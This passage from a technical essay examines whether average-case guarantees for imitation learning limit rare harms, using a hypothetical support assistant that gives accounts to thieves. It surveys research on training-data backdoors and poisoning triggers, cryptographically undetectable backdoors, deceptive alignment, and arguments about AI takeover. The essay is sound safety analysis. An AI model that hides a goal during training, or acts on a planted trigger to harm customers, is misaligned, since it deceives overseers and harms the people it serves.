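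Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the Good–Turing estimate to prove that language models must make certain errors. Their examples are facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, so that knowing one is no help with another. The training data contain only correct answers and "I don't know". Let s be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples n, and let E be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then with probability at least 99%,

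error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log n)/√n − c

Here c measures *miscalibration*. The model gives some answers more than a certain probability, and c is the difference between how often those answers appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if c is not zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower its log loss, so training tends to make c small.

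If 20% of 10 million examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, a well-calibrated model gets at least 15% of birthday questions wrong. With 100,000 examples the bound is useless, because the third term alone subtracts 33 percentage points. The bound is nearly tight for large n, since the paper also describes an algorithm whose error rate is close to s.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

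The theorem shows that log-loss training encourages confident guesses, even where the data contain no basis for them. It doesn't predict how often the support assistant will make mistakes on unfamiliar requests, because a person's habits are less arbitrary than birthdays.

### Tokens that training skipped

Evidence from deployed language models bears on imitators only indirectly, because learning to predict human text is just the first stage of these models' training. Developers then train them further, for example on human ratings of their answers, and this changes their probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. But some of the models researchers have tested, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, learned only to predict text.

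Language models read text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a separate, smaller collection of text, so it can contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data. Contexts containing these tokens are therefore very rare in training, but anyone can create one by typing the token.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find under-trained tokens. Depending on the model, they look for tokens whose internal representations are close to zero or resemble those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary, using prompts that make the right answer obvious. A token counts as *under-trained* if the model never gives it a probability above 1%. A person would copy the string almost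 every time, so the total variation distance between the model and a person is close to 1 in these contexts.

They found such tokens in every model they tested, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could check that their indicators closely track how often each token occurs in it. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo's vocabulary, the model failed on 191. They had already found 175 of these by testing only the most suspicious 2%.

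Tokens may end up under-trained when a model's vocabulary is built from different data than the model is trained on. Pythia's vocabulary comes from its training data, and it had 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, a model of similar size with nearly the same vocabulary but different training data, had 178. In StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens to a single file of Wordle solutions in Swiss German dialects.

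The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including some from 2026, to repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks for 15% of tokens. This figure isn't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because language models often miscount the letters of ordinary words.

Tang and colleagues propose replacing each faulty token with a series of familiar tokens that spell the same text. This fixes 85% of the faulty tokens without changing the model. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when the name had a space in the middle, it correctly described a library of icons. So the model often has the knowledge it needs but fails because the text is in an unfamiliar form, a gap that no list of topics or types of request would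 reveal.

Most of these failures produce nonsense or a wrong answer rather than serious harm. Land and Bartolo warn that people might use under-trained tokens to get around a model's safety training, but they did not test this.

### Planted triggers

Someone who can add documents to the training data can create a bad context instead of searching for one. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds documents that train the model to behave normally except after a certain trigger phrase.

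Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. In these documents, gibberish followed the trigger. The researchers then measured how much the trigger raised the *perplexity* of a model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 already means the text is noticeably broken.

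With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, and perplexity rose by more than 200, but 100 documents were not enough. The attack worked equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

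This suggests that rare data can influence a network more than it affects an average-case guarantee.

In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Without the trigger, the model almost always stayed in English, even after phrases that resembled it. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Ordinary networks can therefore learn to behave almost exactly like the imitator with the bad order number.

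Unlike that imitator, which departed from its data, the poisoned models learned what was in theirs. Because they closely imitate a collection of text that includes the attacker's documents, they are bad imitators of the people the developer wanted to copy. Theorems about average divergence assume that every demonstration comes from the demonstrator, so they don't apply if some come from someone else.

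Further training removes some backdoors, but not reliably. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows planted behaviour through several later stages of training. With one kind of poisoned data, the larger models showed the behaviour more often after later stages than right after pretraining, although results varied widely between training runs. Models that went through the same stages without poisoned data never showed it.

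A backdoor can also be practically impossible to find by testing, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions. Such a backdoor can use a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Suppose a dishonest developer builds an assistant that hands over the account if the email contains a valid signature of its own text, and otherwise behaves like the worker. The developer holds the key and can produce such an email in a moment. Someone who can only send emails and read the replies would have to forge a signature to see the assistant misbehave, which is believed to be infeasible.

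For the support assistant, this means that no amount of ordinary email traffic would give reason for suspicion, and that a small average divergence, even if someone could prove it, would not be evidence that the developer had been honest.

### Would an imitator of humans do something no human has done?

Much of the interest in imitation as a safety strategy concerns outcomes far worse than an assistant giving away accounts. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who gained it would accept humanity's extinction. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans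 well. Training therefore pushes the system towards a target that is safe in this respect.

The argument does not cover lesser harms, since people do hand over accounts without proof. Even for extinction, it works only if the system imitates well in the contexts where a catastrophe is possible, and training ensures good imitation only on average. If those contexts have probability 10⁻⁸ and the system behaves like a human in them one time in a thousand, its average extra loss is the same 7 × 10⁻⁸ nats as before. The log loss does not depend on what the imitator's own action would have led to, so ending the world and misspelling a name can add exactly the same amount to it.

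David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn to pursue a goal optimally in some contexts, because "do this optimally" can be a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner tries to fit all of its data at once. The model "act like a human, except in special contexts A, B and C" would be cumbersome, and learners tend to favor simpler explanations.

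This is a strong reply to the order-number example. A learner could give every candidate policy a starting weight of 2^(−b), where b is the length of the policy's shortest description in bits. Specifying an eight-digit number takes about 27 bits, and describing the whole exception might take 100. The policy with the exception would then start with a weight about 10³⁰ times smaller than the same policy without it. Records with no email from Z don't change this ratio, so the learner would give the exception almost no weight.

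The same calculation shows why poisoning is different. If the exception makes each poisoned record 1,000 times more probable, about ten such records cancel the exception's disadvantage, however many clean records there are. Neural networks aren't learners of this kind, but the calculation at least agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share.

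Simplicity doesn't always favour the human-like policy. A network fails on under-trained tokens by default, and handling them correctly would make it more complex. If a token never occurs in the data, training never rewards the network for learning to handle it.

A more worrying exception would have a short description that picks out the most dangerous contexts. "Imitate humans until you can take over" is much shorter than a list of order numbers. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility of *deceptive alignment*, in which a network contains a process with its own goal. The process performs well in training so that training will leave it unchanged, then pursues its goal once people rely on the system.

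Cohen and Hutter make two main objections to this as a worry about imitators:

- The process would need to believe that it lives in a lasting world, where its output today affects what it can do after training. Predicting human actions never requires this belief, so they see little reason for training to produce it.
- During training, the process contributes nothing except permission for another part of the network to go on imitating humans. A part that always said yes would do this equally well, so they expect training to wear the process down or put it to better use.

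They say the second objection is not conclusive, because it depends on the architecture. The argument becomes more complicated if the same parameters both imitate humans and decide whether to do so, though they think a more careful version still works.

Paul Christiano described another possible source of exceptions in 2016. An ideal predictor considers many explanations of its data, and some of these might involve intelligent beings who supply correct predictions for a long time to insert a well-timed mistake that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an explanation is needlessly complicated. If the beings have to pick our world from a range of important and exploitable worlds, an explanation that picks from the same range without any beings is simpler and fits the data equally well.

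Both disputes depend on whether some simple policy matches human behaviour throughout the training data but departs from it where the stakes are highest. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to doubt that training would find such a policy, but those reasons concern which policies learners tend to arrive at, and none of them follows from a small average loss.

### Blunders and competent failures

In his 2018 argument for worst-case guarantees, Christiano distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs poorly, perhaps behaving erratically or doing what an attacker wants. In a *malign* failure, the system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures, like security holes, can do great damage when the stakes are high, but they don't systematically work against human values. Malign failures do,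 and he considers them a threat to humanity's survival even without any other dangerous technology.

He doesn't think it is necessary or possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He is more hopeful about malign ones, partly because gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, makes a part of the network capable only by improving what that part does on the training data. A part that never or very rarely does anything in training therefore can't be intelligent. So a malign failure has to reuse parts that training has exercised, under conditions that make them behave badly. People could then look for those parts while the system processes ordinary training data, without having to guess the rare context that triggers the failure.

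One reader objected that this seemed to assume networks cannot generalise beyond their training data. Christiano answered that he meant only that the intelligent parts must do something in training, because otherwise nothing would have made them intelligent. He also calls the whole discussion extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

If he is right, the construction at the start of this section is a less frightening model of catastrophe than it looks. Its formula can put any act in Z, including the first step of a brilliant plan to seize power, but a network would need to have learned that kind of planning somewhere. A system that imitates humans does learn some planning, because humans plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from this that anything able to simulate a person's goal-directed reasoning contains the ability to reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is fairly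 good but a bit lazy, and nothing like optimal planning, which would use every available resource. They add that computing a plan to predict a person is different from carrying it out.

Christiano admits that the boundary between benign and malign failures is not sharp. If a system predicts what people want and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction, a small error in the prediction can turn into a powerful search for the wrong thing. Poisoned models are also hard to classify. The gibberish after a trigger is plainly a benign failure in his sense. A model that competently helps with a harmful request after a trigger serves an outside attacker, which he also counts as benign, but it uses skills learned from a great deal of ordinary text.

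His claim is least reassuring for harms that consist of an ordinary action in the wrong context. The support worker transfers accounts whenever customers prove who they are, so her imitator practices transfers thousands of times in training. It needs no further skill to transfer an account to a thief.

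## How far does coverage of the training contexts extend the guarantee?

An average-case guarantee still limits harm in deployment if no kind of context becomes much more common than it was in training. Suppose one recorded email in 10,000 is a transfer request, and thieves raise this to one in ten after the assistant's launch. These emails are then 1,000 times as likely under the deployment distribution Q as under the training distribution P, and every other kind is slightly less likely, so the coverage ratio is 1,000.

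### The coverage ratio

In general, the *coverage ratio* is

C = sup Q(A) / P(A)

over all sets A of contexts that have positive probability under Q. It equals the largest value of the density ratio dQ/dP, and it is infinite if Q gives any probability to contexts that have none under P. For contexts that one can list, such as texts, no single ratio Q(x)/P(x) exceeds C. Therefore

mean TV in deployment = Σₓ Q(x) TV(x) ≤ Σₓ C P(x) TV(x) = C × mean TV in training

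If the mean divergence is 10⁻⁶ in training and C is 1,000, the mean in deployment is at most 10⁻³. At 2,000 emails a day, the limit on extra harmful replies rises from one every 500 days to two a day.

No better bound is possible from C and the average alone. An imitator might copy the worker perfectly except in 1% of transfer requests, where it does something entirely different. Its mean divergence in training is 10⁻⁶. Once transfer requests are a tenth of all email, its mean divergence is exactly 10⁻³, which equals the bound.

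Suppose an attacker always sends the same email, which has probability p under P. Then C = 1/p and the bound is ε/p, where ε is the mean divergence in training. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless once p falls below ε. The imitator with the bad order number shows that this limit is real. Its average divergence is tiny, but a thief who quotes the number gets the account almost every time.

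### Small blind spots

C depends on the worst set of contexts, so one tiny set can make it enormous. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give the example of a model trained on lung scans from before 2019. Its training data contains no cases of COVID-19, so C is infinite even if few of the new patients have the disease.

They measure how much of Q exceeds k times P:

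Dₖ = Σₓ max( Q(x) − k P(x), 0 )

In their paper, Dₖ appears in an upper bound on the expected loss of a system that may abstain, but it also gives a bound for a system that always acts. Q(x) is at most k P(x) plus the excess, and total variation is at most 1 on the excess, so for any k

mean TV in deployment ≤ kε + Dₖ

Another mild version uses the *chi-squared divergence*. Let M = Σₓ Q(x)²/P(x), which is one plus the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. M is also the average of Q(x)/P(x) over deployment contexts, so it is never larger than C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

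mean TV in deployment = Σₓ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · TV(x) ≤ √( M · Σₓ P(x) TV(x)² ) ≤ √(Mε)

The last step uses the fact that TV(x)² is at most TV(x). Here are the three bounds when ε is 10⁻⁶.

| Change between training and deployment | C | M | Cε | √(Mε) | kε + Dₖ with the best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Every email is of a kind that made up 0.1% of training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
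| One kind grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ | 1,000,000 | 101 | useless | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A kind absent from training makes up 0.1% | infinite | infinite | useless | useless | 0.001 |
| An attacker repeats one email of probability 10⁻⁷ | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | useless | useless | useless |

The chi-squared bound is tighter than the coverage-ratio bound when M is smaller than C²ε. This happens when the contexts with very large ratios stay rare even in deployment. But the chi-squared bound takes a square root, so an ε of 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of 10⁻³ even if the distribution of contexts is the same in deployment as in training.

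With the best k, the bound from Dₖ is never worse than √(Mε). This is because max(r − k, 0) is at most r²/(4k) for any ratio r, so Dₖ is at most M/(4k), and setting k = ½√(M/ε) gives √(Mε). But choosing k well requires knowing how the ratios are distributed, while the chi-squared bound requires only M. The chi-squared bound also becomes much tighter if the developer can show that the divergence is evenly spread. For example, if the divergence is 10⁻⁶ in every context, the second-to-last step of the derivation gives a bound of √M × 10⁻⁶.

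### Attackers with poor aim

*Smoothed analysis* studies adversaries who can influence an input without choosing it exactly. It was developed to explain why some algorithms, such as the simplex method for linear programming, are fast in practice even though they are very slow in the worst case. The explanation is that a little randomness in the input is enough to avoid the bad cases.

In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021), the adversary picks a new distribution at every step, after seeing all the earlier inputs and what the algorithm did with them, and the next input is drawn from that distribution. The distribution must be *σ-smooth*, meaning that it makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as the uniform distribution does. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results for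 such adversaries hold with any known distribution in place of the uniform one. If we use P, a σ-smooth adversary is one whose coverage ratio is at most 1/σ. A fixed imitator's expected divergence is then at most ε/σ on every email, however the adversary adapts.

The assumption helps more if the system keeps learning. Suppose the worker approves refunds up to some exact amount on a continuous scale and corrects the assistant after each mistake. An attacker who knows both her limit and the assistant's current guess can always ask for an amount between the two, so the assistant is wrong every time. A smoothed attacker can't do this for long, because his chance of landing in the gap shrinks as the gap narrows. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in hindsight grows roughly as √(T d log(1/σ)) over T steps, where d measures the complexity of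 the rules and is 1 for a simple limit. Even a very small σ raises this bound only slightly, because σ appears only inside a logarithm.

Someone who can type any prompt is not a smoothed adversary, because he can put all his probability on one text, and σ can then be no larger than that text's probability under P. Haghtalab and colleagues say that the definition stops an adversary from concentrating on a worst-case input, and that no interesting result is possible otherwise. The smoothness assumption is reasonable for a robot whose sensors add noise, or for an assistant that serves a broad and slowly changing population of customers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on it for one version of its guarantee for systems that consult a mentor.

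### Groups that the developer can name

The developer often knows in advance which contexts are dangerous. If a group of contexts has probability p in training, the mean divergence within the group is at most ε/p, because restricting P to the group gives a coverage ratio of 1/p. Transfer requests have p = 10⁻⁴, so an overall mean divergence of 10⁻⁶ guarantees a mean of at most 0.01 on them, but an overall mean of 10⁻⁴ guarantees nothing about them.

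The company can get a much stronger guarantee by collecting more examples from the group. Foster and colleagues' proof multiplies one factor per recorded rollout, and it still works if the rollouts come from several groups in fixed numbers. If each group g supplies n_g rollouts, the squared Hellinger distance within each group is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n_g, for all groups at once. Suppose the company stages 100,000 transfer requests and has the worker answer each one. If log(|Π|/δ) is 1,000, the squared distance on transfer requests is at most 0.02. Since the worker hands over the account in 1% of them, the assistant does so in at most 5.8%. With only the original records, the theorem could not rule out an assistant that hands over the account every time. The new bound applies to real requests only if the staged ones resemble them.

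Training can also use *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss of any group instead of the overall average. If that largest loss is low, the average loss is also low on every deployment distribution that mixes the same groups in different proportions, because a mixture's average loss cannot exceed that of its worst group. A company that used group DRO successfully would not need to know how many transfer requests to expect.

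The best-known experiments are in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where a word such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on new data in per cent. The group DRO runs used early stopping.

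| Task | Smallest group in training | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO worked only when early stopping, or some other method, kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end with ordinary settings on the hair-colour task, accuracy on new examples from the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. Both networks were almost perfect on the training examples of every group, so group DRO had almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. A low loss on the recorded transfer requests would similarly be weak evidence about how the system would handle the next one.

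Imitation adds a difficulty that these tasks don't have, because the log loss includes the worker's own variability, which differs between groups. If she answers thank-you notes with one of eight equally likely phrases, even a perfect imitator has a loss of log 8, or 2.08, on them. An imitator that hands over the account in 10% of transfer requests has a loss of only 0.127 on those requests. Group DRO on the log loss would therefore focus on the thank-you notes. To make it focus on the transfer requests, the developer has to estimate and subtract the worker's variability in each group, or compare replies by category.

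Researchers have recently applied group DRO to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, and *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by whether they mention, for example, gender or religion. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) chooses how often to use each system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) in an existing pool. This improved quality on the worst-performing group of questions and barely changed the average. The theory is much further from practice. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves a guarantee for a single artificial neuron and leaves language model pretraining to future work.

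All of these guarantees apply to averages within a group. If the order number 20418833 triggers a handover, it will barely change the average over transfer requests, and nobody would think to create a separate group for emails with that number.

### Asking the human about the imitator's own mistakes

The assistant itself also changes which contexts arise, because its replies become part of the thread. The DAgger method of Ross and colleagues collects demonstrations in exactly those contexts. For the support company it would work like this:

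1. Train an assistant on the worker's own threads.
2. Let the assistant handle new threads, and ask the worker what she would have replied at each point.
3. Add her answers to the records, train a new assistant on everything so far, and repeat.

In early rounds, the worker can write some of the replies herself so that the threads don't all go wrong immediately. At the end, the company keeps the assistant that did best in validation.

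In the proof, each assistant trains only on earlier rounds, and its errors are then measured in the contexts that it reaches by itself in the new round. Any errors it makes there become training data for its successors. For strongly convex losses, a standard result on online learning shows that the assistants' average loss over these rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, so at least one of them does about that well in its own contexts.

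If an assistant's error rate in its own contexts is ε, its expected extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the worker takes over immediately afterwards. If threads have 20 replies, ε is 0.0001, and the worst mistake is a tactless reply that the worker could smooth over at a total cost of 2, the bound is 0.004, compared with 0.04 from the older T²ε bound. But the worker can't undo the theft of an account, so for the most serious mistakes u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the older one.

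The number of rollouts required is also a problem for rare harms. The finite-sample theorem includes a term √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)) for N rounds of m rollouts each, with losses between 0 and 1. Reducing this term to 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) takes about nine trillion rollouts, though Ross and colleagues say a more refined analysis might lower that number.

In one experiment, a human drove a kart around a track in a video game. Imitators trained only on the human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because the laps were very similar and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the imitator stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, imitators trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle and never showed what to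 do right next to one.

These comparisons suggest that the source of the labels matters, and a recent robotics experiment controls for their number. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target (*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*). The arm succeeded in 87.8% of simulated scenes when its 26,373 training labels included some for situations the learner had reached, and in 66.7% when the same number of labels came only from the teacher's runs.

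*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to language models that fix software bugs. A larger model, the teacher, labelled every turn, and a random choice decided whether the teacher or the student acted. The teacher acted less often as training went on. A student with 4 billion parameters then fixed 27.3% of the bugs in a standard test set, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's own runs. Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher, with the student's probabilities first, in contexts that the student reached. With the teacher's runs alone, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

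Foster and colleagues, however, prove that without further assumptions about the policy class, asking the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on log-loss training with ordinary demonstrations. They still think the practical benefits are probably real, and that existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

DAgger's training data covers the contexts that the imitator's own mistakes lead to, but other people still choose how the threads begin. Li and colleagues draw their starting tasks from a fixed distribution, and the theorem of Ross and colleagues assumes that the environment stays the same. *IndustryNav* (2025) warns that a policy trained with DAgger on a few warehouse layouts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The company could hire people to write fraudulent emails and have the worker answer them. This would cover fraud of that kind, but a thief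 who studies the finished assistant could write something different.

DAgger also requires good answers from the human. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger's assumptions fail for language model agents, because an expert can't easily judge one step of a long and partly hidden task and also makes mistakes. The support worker could have similar trouble, since she has to say what she would write partway through a strange conversation she would never have started. Her considered answer may also differ from what she does on a busy afternoon. If the company runs the rounds with real customers, the assistant may give away real accounts while it learns.

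### Is coverage credible for open-ended text?

Almost every long text is new. If each word of a 100-word email is equally likely to be any of 30 words, a particular email has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸. For an attacker who sends exactly that email, the coverage ratio is about 10¹⁴⁸, and multiplying any achievable average divergence by that ratio gives a bound too large to be useful.

Honest customers can also weaken the guarantee, because ratios multiply along a text. Suppose the old customers used each half of the vocabulary equally often, and at every word the new customers are 10% more likely than the old ones to use one half and 10% less likely to use the other. For 100-word emails, C is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. For 1,000-word emails, it is about 10⁴¹. The chi-squared bound is much tighter here, because M grows only by a factor of 1.01 per word. At 1,000 words, M is about 21,000, and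 an average divergence of 10⁻⁶ in training still guarantees one below 0.15 in deployment, though that is a large loss for such a slight change in style.

A developer will probably want to compare kinds of email instead of exact texts. If refund requests rise from 10% of emails to 20%, their ratio is 2, however many new sentences they contain. This calculation is valid if the divergence is the same for all emails of one kind, or if the texts within each kind keep their old distribution. The first condition is an assumption about how the network generalises, and the failures of language models on under-trained tokens show that it can be false even when the topic is familiar. An attacker breaks the second condition by choosing the wording of his emails.

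The developer also can't verify a coverage ratio C by collecting emails. If transfer requests rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the developer can infer that C is at least 100, but not that it is at most 100, since some set of emails too rare to appear in either sample could have a far larger ratio. An upper limit has to come from knowing who can send what.

The company can create such a limit by replacing free text with a form. If the form has five menus of six options each, and the assistant sees only the customer's choices, there are 7,776 possible contexts. If the company trains on all of them equally often, the coverage ratio is at most 7,776 for any deployment distribution, even one produced by a thief who has studied the assistant for months. An average divergence of 10⁻⁶ would then guarantee a divergence below 0.8% in every context.

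## Can divergence be bounded at every context without abstaining?

The form with five menus gets its uniform guarantee by allowing only 7,776 contexts. With a uniform guarantee of ε, the assistant's probability of a harmful reply exceeds the worker's by at most ε in every context, no matter who chooses the context. The guarantee also holds in contexts that the assistant's own mistakes lead to, so over a thread of T replies with the same customer, the assistant's probability of doing harm exceeds the worker's by at most Tε. For 20 replies and an ε of 0.001, that is 2 percentage points.

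Even a uniform ε has to be very small if people can keep trying. If each email gives a thief an extra 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 emails give him a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

No one can list every possible context for free text, so developers would have to guarantee the bound without checking each one. They could try to derive it from the smoothness of the two policies, from statistics, or from a proof about the finished network.

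### Peaks and their neighbourhoods

Suppose each context is a point in a space with d dimensions (d on its own is a number here, not the demonstrator's policy). If the divergence changes only gradually between nearby contexts, a context with a large divergence has neighbours whose divergence is nearly as large. If these contexts are together common enough to raise the average noticeably, a small average rules out a large divergence at any context.

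To make this precise, assume that the divergence is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that it differs between two contexts by at most L times the distance between them. Assume also that the training distribution has a density of at least c throughout the region of interest. Let M be the largest divergence anywhere. Within a distance of M/(2L) from the peak, the divergence is still at least M/2. These contexts form a ball of volume V_d (M/(2L))^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so their probability is at least c times that volume. The average divergence ε is therefore at least

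(M/2) × c V_d (M/(2L))^d

and solving for M gives

M ≤ 2 ( ε L^d / (c V_d) )^(1/(d+1))

The ball must lie entirely inside the region where the density is at least c. If the region is a cube and the peak is at a corner, only 1/2^d of the ball is inside it, and the bound can be up to twice as large.

With L, c and V_d all set to 1, the bound behaves as follows.

| Dimensions | Worst case if the average is 10⁻⁶ | Average needed for a worst case of 0.01 |
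|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.57 | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 100 | no limit below 1 | 4 × 10⁻²³³ |

A better proof would not help much. For example, if all contexts in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are equally likely, and the divergence is a cone that rises with a slope of 1 to 0.33 at the centre, then the average divergence is about 10⁻⁶, because a ball of radius 0.33 fills very little of the cube.

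The density assumption is awkward too, because dangerous contexts are usually rare. If the density near a context is 0.0001 instead of 1, the limit in one dimension rises from 0.002 to 0.2.

Finally, the bound is only usable if L is known. By the triangle inequality for total variation, L can be the sum of two constants that limit how quickly the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities change between contexts. A developer can compute an upper bound on the imitator's constant, though it may be very loose. The support worker's constant is unknown and may be enormous, because she reacts very differently to "I have lost access to my old address" and "I have not lost access to my old address", which differ by one word. If a developer measures distance so that these two emails are far apart, many other emails will probably be far apart too, and each will have fewer neighbours that could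 reveal a problem.

### Spikes between the samples

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows that even a learner that chooses its examples well can't tractably reach high uniform accuracy if all we know about the target is that a network of a certain size can represent it.

In their setting, an unknown function takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number. The learner may query the function at m points, gets exact answers, and can choose each point after seeing the earlier answers. It knows that the function is a *ReLU network*, in which each hidden neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let K be the number of layers, each up to 3d neurons wide, and w the largest permitted weight. To get within 1/1024 of every such function at every point, the learner needs at least

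m ≥ 2^d × w^(dK) × (3d)^(d(K−2))

queries. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

The proof uses functions that are zero everywhere except for a narrow spike, which fairly small networks can represent. Wherever the learner places its m queries, some spike fits between them. Every query then returns zero, as it would for a function that is zero everywhere, so the learner cannot tell the two functions apart and must be wrong about at least one of them. The spike plays the same role as order number 20418833, but it is a small region in a continuous space. It hardly affects the average, which is why the number of examples needed for a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with d.

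Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Networks with bounded weights are Lipschitz, so a learner can query a fine enough grid and use the nearest answer everywhere else. But the number of grid points grows as the d-th power of 1/accuracy, as the lower bound does.

The result shows that realizability, which Foster and colleagues' average-case bound relies on, does little to secure a uniform guarantee. Berner and colleagues make the same kind of assumption about their target, and the learner still can't find the spikes.

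Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. A network trained on 1,000 samples of a one-input function had an average error of 0.0028 and a worst error of 0.19. They also ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned to copy another from up to 100,000 samples. The worst errors were clearly larger than the average ones. In the case they plot, spikes in the original network that fell between samples caused the large errors.

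The theorem concerns the hardest function in the class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical functions are this hard. They also point out that extra knowledge about the target can remove the problem. For example, a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m is determined by its values at m points. A support worker's habits are surely more regular than an arbitrary network with 15 inputs, but using this regularity in a proof would require specifying it exactly.

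### Statistical guarantees for single cases

*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, addresses a closely related problem. It uses a trained model to give, for each new case, a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the simplest version, the developer sets aside some examples, records the model's error on each, and makes every prediction set wide enough to cover slightly more than 95% of those errors. If the new case comes from the same distribution as those examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time, whatever the model or distribution.

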